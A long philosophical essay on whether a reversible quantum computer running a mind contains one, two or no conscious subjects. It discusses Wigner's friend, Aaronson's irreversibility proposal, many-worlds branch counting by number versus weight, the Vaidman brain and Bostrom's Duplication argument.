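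The theorem has less bearing on the number of subjects than its title might suggest. It refers to "the" friend's perception at each time. Someone who counts two subjects after the reading will say that there were two perceptions then, and that the theorem concerns the probability of a link between two moments, but the physics supplies no such link. Someone who counts one subject can say that her memory doesn't persist. The theorem also doesn't apply to a complete reversal, where the memory at two o'clock is always blank and a joint probability is easy to write down.

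Allard Guérin and colleagues end by asking whether the friend before and the friend after are the same agent. They find it conceivable that the two are distinct, but consider this hard to accept because they share many memories. The distinct agents would exist at different times, rather than as two components at the same time. Guérin and colleagues also remark that Lewis's view looks less promising when worlds can interfere. The cancelling memory illustrates the problem, because Lewis's view depends on which later stages belong with which earlier ones, and the survivor's amplitude comes equally from both earlier stages.

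### Whether anyone could notice

In *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* (2023), Schmid, Yīng and Leifer criticised the linearity assumption as too strong. Baumann and Brukner therefore dropped it in *Wigner's friend's memory and the no-signaling principle* (2023) and asked whether the friend could be aware that her memory had changed.

In Baumann and Brukner's example, the friend and a distant physicist, Bob, share many pairs of entangled qubits. The friend measures her qubits and stores each result in a separate register. Bob measures all of his qubits using one of two settings, and then Wigner applies the same fixed measurement to each of the friend's registers together with its qubit. Baumann and Brukner calculate how often a stored result must flip to account for the statistics before and after Wigner's measurement. A quarter of the results flip with one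 of Bob's settings, and about 96 per cent flip with the other.

If the friend could sense whether most of her records had changed, even without knowing which ones, she would know which setting Bob had chosen, and Bob could use this to send her messages faster than light. Baumann and Brukner take this as a strong argument that she can't have even such a vague awareness. She loses her knowledge of the earlier result and can't tell that anything has changed.

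The flipping rates depend on some choices, because the equations can have several solutions. Baumann and Brukner simplify their example by assuming that the flips depend as little as possible on Bob's results, but they say that the possibility of signalling doesn't depend on this assumption. A many-worlds believer would also object that there was no single earlier result to flip. On that view, the survivor notices nothing for the simpler reason that her thoughts depend on the machine's current state. In the cancellation example, this is exactly the state of a program that read a definite 0 and was never in a superposition, so both programs would give the same answer if the operator asked whether they used to be two people.

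## Whether consciousness needs irreversible records

Anyone who counts two subjects in the closed machine assumes that a computation can be conscious even if an operator could undo every step of it. In 2014 Aaronson explored the opposite assumption, that a conscious system has to do things nobody can ever undo, as part of its own operation. The reversed machine would then have contained no one at half past twelve, and we would not have to ask what happened to the two versions when the operator restored the program.

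He offers this as speculation. He admits that he has no first-principles argument he finds convincing, and he recommends the idea because so many puzzles would disappear if it were true. Decoherence would be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, since it also happens constantly in asteroids. The idea doesn't imply that the brain is a quantum computer or that minds cause decoherence.

### Two conditions

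The first condition is that the system keeps irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large, lasting records that anyone could copy. A Geiger counter does this whenever a single decaying atom makes it click, but nobody thinks Geiger counters are conscious, so Aaronson adds that the system must also lack what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer".

A system has a clean digital layer if an outside observer could in principle obtain a large-scale description of it without destroying it, and then use that description to predict very accurately how the system will respond to its surroundings. The description may include quantum uncertainty, but only as random noise with known statistics. A laptop has such a layer. It gives off heat, so it causes plenty of irreversible decoherence, but what it computes depends only on its transistor voltages. Someone who measured those voltages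 could build a second laptop that gave the same responses.

Aaronson considers it an open question whether a brain has such a layer. Predicting a particular person's behavior might require knowing the state of individual ion channels, or other details that nobody could measure without wrecking the brain. If tiny robots could one day copy brains and predict what the originals would do, he would conclude that his proposal was wrong.

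Two years later, in *Can computers become conscious?*, a reply to Roger Penrose, Aaronson traced the fluctuations back to the beginning of the universe. If someone knew the complete quantum state, at some earlier time, of everything that could have influenced you, they could predict you and make a copy. To rule this out, the fluctuations that a conscious being amplifies must have gone unmeasured and unrecorded since the very early universe.

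Aaronson also uses the proposal to count minds. If a computer runs the same simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors, he says there could be three minds only if each run is tied to a different set of decoherence events. Under the proposal, a gigantic table listing a person's response to every possible conversation would contain no mind unless someone built it without a clean digital layer.

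### No one in the machine

A quantum computer can show interference between two runs of a program only if its engineers protect the program from outside disturbance. That protection prevents the amplification that the first condition requires. So if the proposal is right, no component that an operator could recombine was ever a mind. Aaronson applies this to Wigner's friend and concludes that, at least while the experiment lasts, "there was nothing that it was like to be" the friend. In Deutsch's version, no conscious subject would have written the note reporting one definite result.

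The open machine also fails to qualify if we apply both conditions. Like the program connected to the Geiger counter, it is an ordinary program that receives a random bit, and the operator knows the bit's statistics because she prepared the qubit. The complete proposal therefore implies that none of the three machines contains a subject, and it contradicts the assumption that a mind-program would be conscious on a laptop.

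We can keep that assumption and adopt only the requirement of permanent records. On the many-worlds interpretation, the open machine then contains two subjects and the closed machine contains none. This weaker version is more useful for our question because it separates the effect of reversibility from general doubts about digital minds.

For human observers, Aaronson suggests that the proposal reconciles many worlds with the Copenhagen interpretation. A believer in many worlds can say that a measurement splits the observer, while a Copenhagen physicist can treat the other outcomes as things that might have happened, because no experiment could bring a conscious observer's branches back together. This may be an acceptable reconciliation in physics, but it doesn't determine the number of subjects. If the quantum state is real and never collapses, the other branch still contains a working brain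 that leaves its own permanent records, so Wallace's reasons for counting a second observer still apply.

### Interference and raising the dead

Aaronson supports the link between reversibility and consciousness with an argument about Schrödinger's cat. To prove that the cat was in a coherent superposition, an experimenter must be able to distinguish two states:

plus = (|alive⟩ + |dead⟩)/√2
minus = (|alive⟩ − |dead⟩)/√2

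Suppose an experimenter makes the live and dead components of a cat's state interfere by applying an operation U to the live component and an operation V to the dead one, so that both end in the same state. She could then turn a dead cat into a live one by applying V and then undoing U. Aaronson asks in what sense the cat had ever been dead.

In 2020 he, Yosi Atia and Leonard Susskind turned this into a theorem in *On the hardness of detecting macroscopic superpositions*. The main idea needs only three steps:

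1. Run the circuit that distinguishes plus from minus, and let it write its verdict on a spare qubit.
2. Reverse the sign of the amplitude wherever the verdict is "minus".
3. Run the circuit backwards.

This leaves plus unchanged and reverses the sign of minus. A live cat is (plus + minus)/√2, so it becomes (plus − minus)/√2, which is a dead cat. The same steps turn a dead cat into a live one. The procedure takes about twice as much computation as detecting the interference.

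A less reliable detector gives a less reliable swap. If the circuit correctly identifies plus three times in four, and minus equally often, the amplitude for swapping one cat for the other averages one half, so the swap succeeds at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two starting states.

Conversely, someone who can swap the two cats can usually detect their interference. The exception is an operation that turns |alive⟩ into |dead⟩ and |dead⟩ into −|alive⟩. Apart from an overall sign, it exchanges the plus and minus superpositions, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

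The theorem is a striking reason to think that nobody will ever see the interference in a cat, but swapping the two states is routine in the closed machine. The operator uncomputes the run, flips the qubit from 0 to 1 and runs the program again, and a program that remembered a 0 now remembers a 1.

The theorem shows how much control an experimenter would have, but it doesn't show that no one was conscious. Aaronson's question about the cat is a good one because we normally use "dead" for a condition that no one comes back from. "Thinking about a 0" doesn't imply anything irreversible, and changing the memory afterwards doesn't cancel the experience, just as the sedated patient's amnesia doesn't.

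### Photons that never come back

It is also hard to say what counts as irreversible. In a comment below the talk, francis pointed out that experimenters can sometimes recover the interference by gaining more control over the surroundings. Aaronson agreed completely and said this was why he had looked to cosmology for something more fundamental.

Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, photons that leave the Earth today and meet nothing on the way will eventually pass beyond a horizon from which they can never return. If they carry a record of what someone saw, nobody can ever gather everything needed to recombine the branches. Raphael Bousso and Susskind had already suggested something similar as an account of measurement.

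If we lived in anti-de Sitter space, a kind of universe that physicists study in theories of gravity, everything that left would eventually reflect off the boundary and return, and the branches would recombine. If consciousness requires permanent records, nothing in such a universe could be conscious. Aaronson says that if we discovered we lived in one, it would be "stupid" to conclude that none of us had ever been conscious. He would conclude that his proposal had failed. That is sensible, but it makes a claim about what minds are depend on a measurement of the large-scale shape of space.

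A commenter called wolfgang raised a similar problem with an ordinary movable mirror. In the thought experiment, photons escaping from a thinking quantum computer travel down a channel towards the mirror. A radioactive device determines, with equal chances, whether the mirror sends them back or lets them go. The question is whether the computer is conscious in half the runs, in all of them, or in a superposition of conscious and unconscious.

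Aaronson chose none of these and said that the computer is probably never conscious. In his view, that the photons could have come back is evidence that the computer is not conscious, even in a run where they escape. This answer at least avoids the earlier problem of two branches with a shared past that counts as containing a mind in one branch but not in the other.

However, this makes distant objects matter in a strange way. Suppose two people have identical brains and sit in identical rooms, but one of them is surrounded by a perfect mirror ten light years away. The mirror can't affect that person for ten years, but it might already determine whether they have a mind. Aaronson accepts a larger version of this. If aliens could put the Earth inside a perfectly reflecting boundary without interfering with our brains, his view would imply that humans were never conscious, whether or not the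 aliens ever came. Since we are conscious, he would again take this to refute the view. He doubts that the aliens could do it, because any real mirror would probably decay or leak long before the branches recombined.

Aaronson also accepts that it might take billions of years to find out whether a record was permanent, and so whether something alive today meets the condition. Steane accepted a similar dependence on the future for observations, but his definition had no implications about who has experiences. Aaronson says this dependence would be a fatal problem if we ever had to know which things are conscious to answer an ordinary question in physics, but he thinks we don't.

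### A conversation in a sealed box

One of the commenters, Daniel Freeman, imagined a quantum computer simulating two copies of himself talking in a well-insulated room. The simulation is reversible, but he saw no reason why the conversation should feel different to them. They would say what the real Freeman would say, including that they were conscious.

This suggests that if the simulated speakers are not conscious, consciousness isn't what makes anyone talk about it. Aaronson first replied that a simple chatbot can also claim to be conscious. When an objector specified a simulation of every neuron, Aaronson added that an engineer could run a second copy, get the same answers, and trace how the code produced each one. He expects that people who saw this would come to think the simulation is no more conscious than a book.

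Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, defended Aaronson's position with the example of a smoke machine. If it imitates the smoke of a burning building well enough, the fire brigade will come, but it doesn't follow that smoke from real fires has nothing to do with burning. The comparison is imperfect because a smoke machine makes smoke by a different method from a fire, while a neuron-by-neuron simulation produces its words through the same organisation of causes and effects as the brain, and a functionalist takes a mind to be that organisation.

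Dan Haffey suggested an experiment. Raise simulated people from childhood without letting them hear anything about consciousness, and see whether they come up with the idea themselves. Aaronson called this one of the toughest questions he had received, and proposed dividing the simulated people into two groups. One group believes it is made of ordinary flesh and blood. The other knows that it consists of programs and can make exact copies of its members. He considered three outcomes:

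- Neither group takes any interest in consciousness, which would suggest that something about our brains makes us talk about it.
- Both groups write the same kinds of books about it as we do, which he agrees would severely weaken his view.
- The first group writes such books, but the second, knowing that its members can be copied and predicted, comes to very different opinions.

He thought the third outcome most likely. It would show that beliefs about being copied influence what people say about consciousness. But it would not help his proposal much, because the members of the first group are also programs. They would be unconscious on his view, and they would still have written our books about what it is like to be conscious.

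Kent (2016), in *Quanta and Qualia*, gives a more general reason to resist this separation between experience and behaviour. Our experiences contain much information that helps us survive. Pleasure mostly goes with things that are good for us, such as food and friendship, and pain with things that are bad for us, such as injury and thirst. If experience had no effect on matter, someone who felt nothing, or enjoyed the danger, could escape from a tiger just as well as someone who felt afraid, so evolution could not explain this match. Kent concludes that consciousness has effects, though he acknowledges that all of this is highly debatable.

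If he is right, physicists might sometimes need to know what is conscious to predict how matter will behave. Aaronson says that dependence on the far future would be fatal in this situation, because an event today would depend on whether some photons bounce off a mirror long afterwards. Kent suggests that conscious observers may deviate slightly from quantum dynamics, and he wants experiments on quantum systems that include observers. Such a deviation would also undermine the linearity argument for counting a mind in each component.

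### Heat from error correction

A quantum computer large enough to run a mind would not be fully closed, because it would have to correct errors constantly, and correcting them is irreversible.

The simplest scheme stores each logical qubit in three physical ones, so that a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. If a stray field flips the middle qubit, the state becomes a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. The machine now checks whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. Both checks give "no" in both components, so the middle qubit must have flipped, and the machine flips it back. (This scheme handles only bit flips. Practical codes must also correct errors in the signs of the amplitudes.)

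The checks reveal where the fault was, but not whether the stored value is 0 or 1. The machine writes their results on spare qubits, then resets those qubits for the next round, which releases their randomness into the surroundings as heat. The machine does this repeatedly while the two components of the program remain fully able to interfere.

The machine turns microscopic fluctuations into permanent classical records, as Aaronson's first condition seems to require, but these records describe faults in the hardware. The program computes the same thoughts whichever qubits failed. Aaronson says that a laptop's irreversibility can be "cleanly decoupled" from its information processing, and so can this machine's. He also says that a simulation under this kind of protection would not be conscious on his view.

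His answer is consistent, but it relies heavily on the requirement that the irreversible events be part of the system's own operation. Microscopic accidents must be able to affect what the system does next in ways that no outsider can model, so producing entropy isn't enough. One commenter complained that this denies consciousness to any well-engineered system and makes consciousness depend on something like shoddy design. Under this requirement, an engineer who made a person's neurons more resistant to noise would eventually eliminate that person's consciousness, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

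A program's answer might seem a better example of an irreversible record than its waste heat. In *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a LessWrong discussion thread, one participant imagined an operator who records a simulated person's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and then reverses the simulation. Another participant objected that a process hasn't been fully reversed if any record of it survives.

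That is true of the world as a whole. But if every component contains the same proof, the machine itself can still return exactly to its starting state, as it does with Deutsch's note. The copy is permanent but doesn't amplify any microscopic accident, so it wouldn't meet Aaronson's condition.

### Alice and her room

Luke Somers, another commenter, argued that local irreversibility is enough. He imagined a quantum computer containing a program called Alice, a much larger store of qubits called Alice's Room, and a separate store for error correction. Alice takes fresh 0s from her Room and returns used bits that may be 0 or 1.

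Alice needs the fresh bits to do ordinary logic with reversible gates. If a Toffoli gate's target bit starts as 0, it ends as 1 only when the other two bits are both 1. If it starts as 1, the result is reversed. Alice keeps the target bit and throws the other two into the Room. She can therefore think properly only while the Room still has fresh bits. When they run out, she makes mistakes and, as Somers puts it, chokes on her own waste heat.

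After a while, a quantum coin toss decides whether the Room releases its used bits into outer space or the operator runs Alice and the Room backwards to their starting state. There is only one history up to the toss, and Somers thinks it is nonsense to call Alice conscious in one case and unconscious in the other.

Aaronson did not answer Somers's comment, but his reply about the mirror could apply here too. By that reasoning, Alice is conscious in neither case because the operator could have reversed everything. Somers saw an important difference between the examples because wolfgang's computer does nothing irreversible unless its photons escape, whereas Alice constantly discards information that, from her position, is gone.

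The local condition works much better in a closed universe. People in anti-de Sitter space would be conscious for as long as they could get rid of their waste heat, whatever happened in the distant future, which is surely the right answer. The condition also implies that a reversed thought happens only once, because during the reversal the Room's used bits flow back into Alice and come out clean, so she isn't discarding anything.

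But the local condition no longer excludes minds that an operator can recombine. An ordinary program made reversible has to store leftover information from its earlier steps, and that store can serve as Alice's Room. If the program reads a superposed bit, each component of the superposition has its own Alice, who discards information into her own version of the Room. So someone who accepts functionalism, many worlds and the local condition can still count two subjects in the closed machine until the clean bits run out or the operator starts the reversal.

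### Degrees of irreversibility

Both the local and the permanent condition seem to need a threshold. Wolfgang asked whether a quantum computer would suddenly become conscious when a single photon escaped. Aaronson replied that one photon carries away too little information to make a difference, but he didn't say how many would be enough.

Freeman preferred to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. The obvious measure is how much interference has been lost. On that measure, the machine described earlier that leaks one particle a minute would go from not conscious to more than 99 per cent conscious in about 44 minutes, without any change in its thinking. After that the scale would be almost useless, because a chip that had leaked a hundred photons would score practically the same as a human brain.

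A better measure might be how hard it would be to undo what has happened. To measure this, we could use the size of the smallest circuit that could detect the interference, which the theorem about cats closely ties to the size needed for the swap. A cat in a room full of air would score far higher than a program on a protected chip. This measure doesn't depend on cosmology, and it doesn't saturate after a hundred photons. But a program that had run for a year would usually score higher than one that had run for a day, because there would be more to undo, and it's hard to see why that should make its present experience any more conscious.

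A graded condition changes how much experience each component has, but the number of subjects still depends on the rule used to identify the components. If the two components of the closed machine are each slightly conscious, there are two slightly conscious subjects rather than a fraction of one.

After Aaronson's talk, several people suggested making consciousness relative to an observer, and he was happy to do so. On this view, if aliens were running our universe as a simulation that they could copy and rewind, they should regard us as unconscious, while we should regard one another as conscious. Likewise, the operator of a closed machine simulating a room would count no conscious subjects in it, but the room's inhabitants would count one another.

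This removes the dependence on the far future, but it changes the question from who is conscious to who should regard whom as conscious. A rule that answers the second question may be all that an outsider can use. But if an inhabitant of the simulated room has a headache, the headache is hers, and she can know that it hurts without knowing whether the operator could reverse the machine. If she has no experiences, there is nobody for whom the inhabitants' count could be right.

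## Counting subjects by number or by weight

If the components of the machine's state do contain separate subjects, they can be counted by number or by weight. The difference was hidden in most of the examples so far because both readings of the qubit had the same weight. Suppose instead that the qubit gives 0 with weight 0.9 and 1 with weight 0.1. Counting by number gives one subject who read 0 and one who read 1, while counting by weight makes the first nine tenths of the total and the second one tenth.

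### Why branches have no definite number

Counting by number is a problem in the open machine because Wallace denies that branches have a number. How many histories a physicist finds in the quantum state depends on how finely she describes them. If she records only what the program prints, she gets two. If she also records which of ten regions a dust grain in the room occupies, she can get twenty, and with a thousand regions, two thousand. These extra histories are genuine branches. Saunders (2022) notes in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* that even the faint microwave radiation filling the universe can decohere the different positions of a speck of dust, so every run of an experiment produces huge numbers of branches for each result.

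If she keeps refining the description, she eventually reaches histories that still interfere with one another and so aren't branches, but there is no exact point where this happens. Khawaja's *Conquering Mount Everett* quotes a passage from Wallace's 2012 book, which concludes that the question of how many branches there are "does not, ultimately, make sense". Wallace's earlier count of two observers in the open machine, where he described the observer as surviving in "two diverging copies (of different weights)", is therefore best understood as a count of readings.

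Physicists are still looking for an exact definition of a branch. Riedel (2025), in *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!*, compares two recent proposals. Weingarten divides the quantum state in the way that best balances having few branches against having simple ones. This gives an exact answer, but it depends on a free parameter that sets the balance. Taylor and McCulloch instead define branches as components that are easy to tell apart but hard to make interfere. Several incompatible divisions of the same state can meet this definition.

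One measurement of the closed machine's input qubit tells the two components apart, but to make them interfere the operator has to uncompute everything the program has done. Unless there is a shortcut, this gets harder the longer the program runs. Under Taylor and McCulloch's definition, the components would therefore qualify as branches after a long enough run, even though no information had escaped. *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World* (2024) treats being a branch as relative to a set of possible operations, and on that view the number of branches is indeterminate until someone specifies the set.

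Khawaja replies that vagueness doesn't make counting pointless. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but a million grains are enough on any reasonable definition. Similarly, some claims about the number of branches could be true on every acceptable precise definition of "branch". *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) adds that an undefined number of branches wouldn't prove that probabilities follow weight. If probability depended on the number of branches and there were no such number, the probabilities would be undefined too.

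The closed machine mostly avoids this problem if we divide its state in the computational basis. The program's memory is made of bits, so two memories are either the same string or different strings. If the program reads ten qubits, there are exactly 1,024 different records it can end up with. A believer in many worlds therefore can't reject counting by number here on the grounds that there is no definite number.

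### Saunders's equal-weight count

Saunders thinks the traditional way of counting branches fails for a different reason. The number of branches in which a detector shows a 1 depends on how many ways the detector and its surroundings can respond to a 1. So a qubit with a weight of one in a billion for 1 produces as many 1-branches as a qubit with a weight of one half, and only a weight of exactly zero produces none. Since no laboratory can align its equipment perfectly, the weight is never exactly zero in practice, and the traditional count gives the same ratio of 1-branches to 0-branches for practically every state.

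He proposes dividing the quantum state into branches of equal weight and counting those. Choose a small amplitude τ and group the histories so that each group has an amplitude of size τ, and therefore a weight of τ². The weights of branches that don't interfere add up, so a result with weight w contains w/τ² branches. For our qubit the numbers are:

| Weight of each branch | Branches with a 0 | Branches with a 1 | Ratio |
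|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.00001 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 to 1 |

The number of equal-weight branches depends on an arbitrary choice, but the ratio between outcomes doesn't, and it always agrees with the Born rule apart from small rounding errors. Saunders took the idea from Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 counted the possible states of a gas by dividing them into cells of equal size. The size of the cells made no difference to the ratios he needed. If each equal-weight branch contains one subject, nine times as many people read a 0 as read a 1, though we can't say how many people read either.

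Khawaja objects that decoherence already defines branches as the parts of the state that don't interfere, and that on any acceptable threshold for interference, their numbers don't follow the weights. Saunders groups histories by weight, without consistent regard for how much they interfere, so Khawaja thinks Saunders is counting something other than branches. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) similarly objects that the equal-weight rule follows neither from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics nor from Saunders's own idea of probability as a kind of frequency.

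Khawaja also doesn't see why the number of subjects has to change smoothly with the state. Whether a system has an exact energy is a legitimate physical question, even though a tiny change to the state can alter the answer. Sudden changes seem even more reasonable for the number of subjects, since a whole number can only change by jumping.

Counting by number has a serious problem, even in a closed machine, if every component with a nonzero weight counts equally. No gate on a quantum computer is perfect. A gate that turns a qubit slightly too far leaves a little amplitude on the wrong value. After enough of these errors, a vast number of bit strings have some amplitude, including strings that the program should never have produced. Some of them could be working versions of the program with quite different memories. The number of subjects would then depend more on gate errors than on the question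 the engineer asked.

Saunders's rule avoids this problem but has another in the closed machine. After the program has read one qubit, its state has only two components. The machine has no surroundings to divide the component with weight 0.9 into nine histories, so it isn't clear where the other eight subjects who read a 0 would be.

### Ten measurements

Counting by number and counting by weight conflict more as the program reads more qubits. If it reads ten qubits, each of which gives 0 with weight 0.9, and remembers all the results, there are 1,024 possible sequences. A sequence with k zeros has weight 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k).

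| Zeros in the sequence | Number of sequences | Share by number | Share by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| 9 | 10 | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| 8 | 45 | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 6 | 210 | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% | 0.15% |
| 4 or fewer | 386 | 37.7% | 0.015% |

Only 56 of the sequences, or 5.5 per cent, contain eight or more zeros, but they carry 93 per cent of the weight. With a hundred qubits, fewer than one sequence in a billion would contain eighty or more zeros, but those sequences would carry more than 99.9 per cent of the weight.

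If the program gives every future subject an equal chance before it reads the ten qubits, it should expect to remember about five zeros. Physicists who do experiments like this see about nine. *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014) accepts that an observer can't feel the amplitude of her own branch, which makes equal chances tempting, but calls the result of assigning them "empirically disastrous". If many worlds is true, the program has to base its expectations on the weights of the branches.

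Khawaja uses the same mismatch against the many-worlds theory. He argues that a rational observer in a branching world would count branches, and that the theory therefore predicts the wrong frequencies. One of his arguments is that counting makes an observer's successors as accurate as possible overall. Suppose the program reads one qubit, with weight 0.9 on 0 and 0.1 on 1, and assigns probability x to having read 0 before it checks its memory. A standard penalty for inaccuracy is (1 − x)² for the subject who read 0 and x² for the subject who read 1. The sum of these penalties is smallest when x = 1/2, but the weighted sum, 0.9(1 − x)² + 0.1x², is smallest when x = 0.9. So the argument works only if the successors' errors count equally, which is the point in dispute.

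Wallace has another objection to simple branch counting. Suppose the program measures a second qubit only if the first one gave 0. There are two branches after the first measurement and three after the second, and in two of those three the first qubit gave 0. The probability of the first 0 would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3 because of a later measurement. Khawaja answers by counting the branches when the observer looks at the first result. The probability is 1/2 if she looks straight away and 2/3 if she looks only after the second measurement. This is consistent, but it means that she could change what to expect from a measurement just by waiting to look.

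The best argument for following weight starts with equal amplitudes. According to Saunders, David Deutsch's and Wallace's derivations of the Born rule rest on the idea that an observer should be indifferent between results with the same amplitude. Unequal weights reduce to this case. Suppose the operator has a ten-position dial that the program never reads. If the program has read a 0 (weight 0.9), she puts the dial in an equal superposition of positions 1 to 9. If it has read a 1 (weight 0.1), she sets the dial to 10. The state now has ten components with a weight of 0.1 each, and the program has read a 0 in nine of them. Indifference between the ten gives a probability of 9/10 for having read a 0. Turning a dial elsewhere shouldn't affect what the program has read, so the probability must have been 9/10 before she turned it.

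Someone who counts branches can reject the last step, because the operator has increased the number of components. But then anyone with a dial could change what the program ought to believe about its own memory without altering the program, which most people would consider a good reason to stop counting branches.

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks such derivations still assume too much. In *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015), he explains that Everett used the word "maverick" for branches where the Born rule seems to fail. In our example, one of the 1,024 subjects remembers ten 1s and would reasonably conclude that the qubits nearly always give 1. Hsu says arguments about what a rational observer should believe are circular because they assume she isn't in a maverick branch. The frequencies we see are good evidence that we aren't in one, but they don't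 explain why we aren't.

### Lower expectations and lesser subjects

None of this shows that the subject who remembers ten 1s is any less of a subject. Her weight is one in ten billion, so the program shouldn't expect to become her, but that doesn't determine whether she exists.

Number and weight would be closely connected if Saunders's rule gave the number of subjects. The program should then expect a 0 because more subjects will remember a 0, and each subject would count equally. Alternatively, a high-weight subject might somehow be more real. Saunders mentions that Vaidman has suggested interpreting amplitude as a "degree of existence", and *Many Retrocausal Worlds* describes branches as having different thicknesses. Or weight might be a guide to what to expect and how to bet without measuring an amount of anything.

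The linearity of quantum mechanics is a strong reason to doubt that weight affects experience. If we multiply a component's amplitude by 0.01, every later state of the program in that component stays the same apart from this factor. The program has the same thoughts and gives the same reports, so it could never notice if a low weight made its headache fainter. Functionalists therefore have no reason to believe that weight has this effect.

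On the many-worlds interpretation, ordinary decoherence constantly divides each person's branch, so any particular version of you has far less weight today than it did yesterday. If less weight meant thinner experience, everyone's experience would have almost disappeared by now. A defender of the idea can reply that only relative weight matters, because all the branches shrink together. But then a subject's weight measures how she compares with others, not how much experience she has.

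*Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) asks what it could mean to treat a world and its inhabitants as irrelevant because of their low weight, when the theory says that they definitely exist. It does give one physical reason to be careful about tiny branches, since much larger ones can interfere with them significantly. If this interference disrupts the pattern of causes and effects in a branch, a functionalist can deny that the branch contains a mind, because the program no longer works. But a low-weight component of a well-built closed machine needn't have this problem.

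Weight also can't replace the number of subjects. While the program is running in every component, the components' weights add up to 1, whether there is one component or 1,024. If we took that total as the number of subjects, we would count one subject at every stage of all three machines. Weight is useful for dividing expectations among the subjects, but we need another rule to count them.

### The Vaidman brain

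Aaronson describes a thought experiment in which a simulated person answers a question even though the total weight of the simulation ever having run is tiny. He calls it the Vaidman brain, after the problem of detecting a bomb in a package without setting it off.

The operator starts with a control qubit, where 0 means "don't ask" and 1 means "ask", and chooses a small angle ε, such as 0.001. The control starts at 0, and she repeats three steps:

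1. She rotates the control by ε towards 1. If it was at 0, this gives "ask" an amplitude of almost exactly ε.
2. In the "ask" component, she runs the simulated brain, which answers the question. A fresh bit outside the machine changes from 0 to 1 if the answer is yes.
3. She uncomputes the brain.

If the answer is no, the outside bit stays at 0, just as it does in the component where nobody asked. Nothing has recorded whether the brain ran, so the two components can still interfere and the rotations add up. After k rounds the amplitude for "ask" is sin(kε). After 1/ε = 1,000 rounds it is sin(1) = 0.84, a weight of 0.71. If she continues to 1,571 rounds, the control reaches 1 almost exactly.

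If the answer is yes, the outside bit distinguishes the two components, and the rotations can't add up. Each round splits off an "ask" component with a weight of about ε², or one in a million. The rest goes back to the start with the control at 0. After 1,000 rounds, the total weight of the components in which the brain ever ran is

1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001

In the remaining 99.9 per cent of the weight, the brain never ran and the control is still at 0. A reading of 0 means yes, although after only 1,000 rounds a no answer would also give 0 about 29 per cent of the time. Using 1,571 rounds nearly eliminates this error, and in the yes case the total weight in which the brain ran rises only to about 0.0016.

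So if the answer is yes, the operator gets it from someone who almost certainly wasn't asked. If the answer is no, however, the weight of the "ask" component adds up to about 270 over the 1,000 rounds, as if the brain had run 270 times on an ordinary computer. The two cases differ by a factor of more than 250,000 by weight, but they are much more alike by number, since both include a thousand runs in which somebody considers the question.

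The operator can also do this without leaving a record or memory of the question anywhere. A yes reverses the sign of the "ask" component instead of changing an outside bit. The next rotation cancels that component instead of adding to it, so the brain runs with amplitude ε in every second round and not at all in the others. The total weight falls to about 0.0005.

Aaronson asks whether the person was conscious only in the small part of the quantum state where the simulation ran, or whether the entire system was conscious. The fact that the operator got an answer doesn't show that the entire system was conscious. Suppose someone secretly replaced the brain with a device that blocked the "ask" component in every round. The control would stay near 0, and the operator would read this as a yes, although no brain had run in any component. Her reading is evidence about the brain only because she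 knows that a no would have let the amplitude build up. She learns what the brain would do, which doesn't require anyone to be conscious in the component where it didn't run.

A functionalist should therefore find subjects only where the simulation runs, however low the weight. The no case also shows that we can't treat a low-weight component as absent if a later operation could combine it with others. A thousand weights of one in a million add up to only 0.001, but the corresponding amplitudes, each 0.001, can add up to nearly 1.

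### Identical minds on ordinary computers

Ordinary computers raise a similar question about quantity. Suppose two of them run the same mind-program on the same input. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the view that this produces two experiences "Duplication" and the view that it produces only one "Unification". In *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006), he defends Duplication, partly on moral grounds and partly because Unification would make it hard to learn from evidence.

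His example is the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, which is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If the universe is infinite, then somewhere a few observers have faulty instruments that show 3.1 degrees. We trust our reading because far more observers see the right value than a wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, every possible experience of seeing 2.7 or 3.1 would occur exactly once. We would then have no reason to trust our reading.

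Unification also makes your experience depend on distant events. If a brain in another galaxy had already been in the state yours is about to enter, your brain would add no new experience. Bostrom finds this very hard to believe. The only defender of Unification he found in print was Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains on an operating table exchanging parts bit by bit until each is made of the other's matter. Zuboff argued that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that at every stage there are two brains, each with its own experience.

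He then asks at what point splitting a computer lengthwise turns one mind into two. The computer's copper wires and components are thick enough to divide down the middle. He first imagines a plane running along the inside of every wire, with no current crossing it. Next he puts a thin sheet of insulation there, and finally he pulls the halves apart, leaving two complete computers running the same program.

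Imagining a plane that divides a computer's wires into top and bottom halves changes nothing, and moving the halves apart once they are insulated from each other shouldn't create a mind. Bostrom concludes that the second experience appears when the insulation is added, even though the currents stay the same. The insulation matters because it changes what the halves would do if something changed. Without it, current blocked in the top half of a wire would flow through the bottom half, whereas insulated halves would each respond to a blockage or a new input on their own.

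On this account, a computer with thick wires doesn't have more experience than one with thin wires, though it contains enough copper to make several computers. If a component's weight is like the thickness of a wire, this suggests that a component with a weight of 0.9 is one subject rather than nine.

The insulation can also be partial. If we double each logic gate but join the wires again after every gate, no separate part is large enough to have an experience, so there is still one mind. As the doubled sections get longer, they eventually contain enough of the program to have experiences of their own. Bostrom also considers insulation that lets signals through at random. He argues that some arrangements of this kind produce a fractional number of identical experiences, which could be between one and two.

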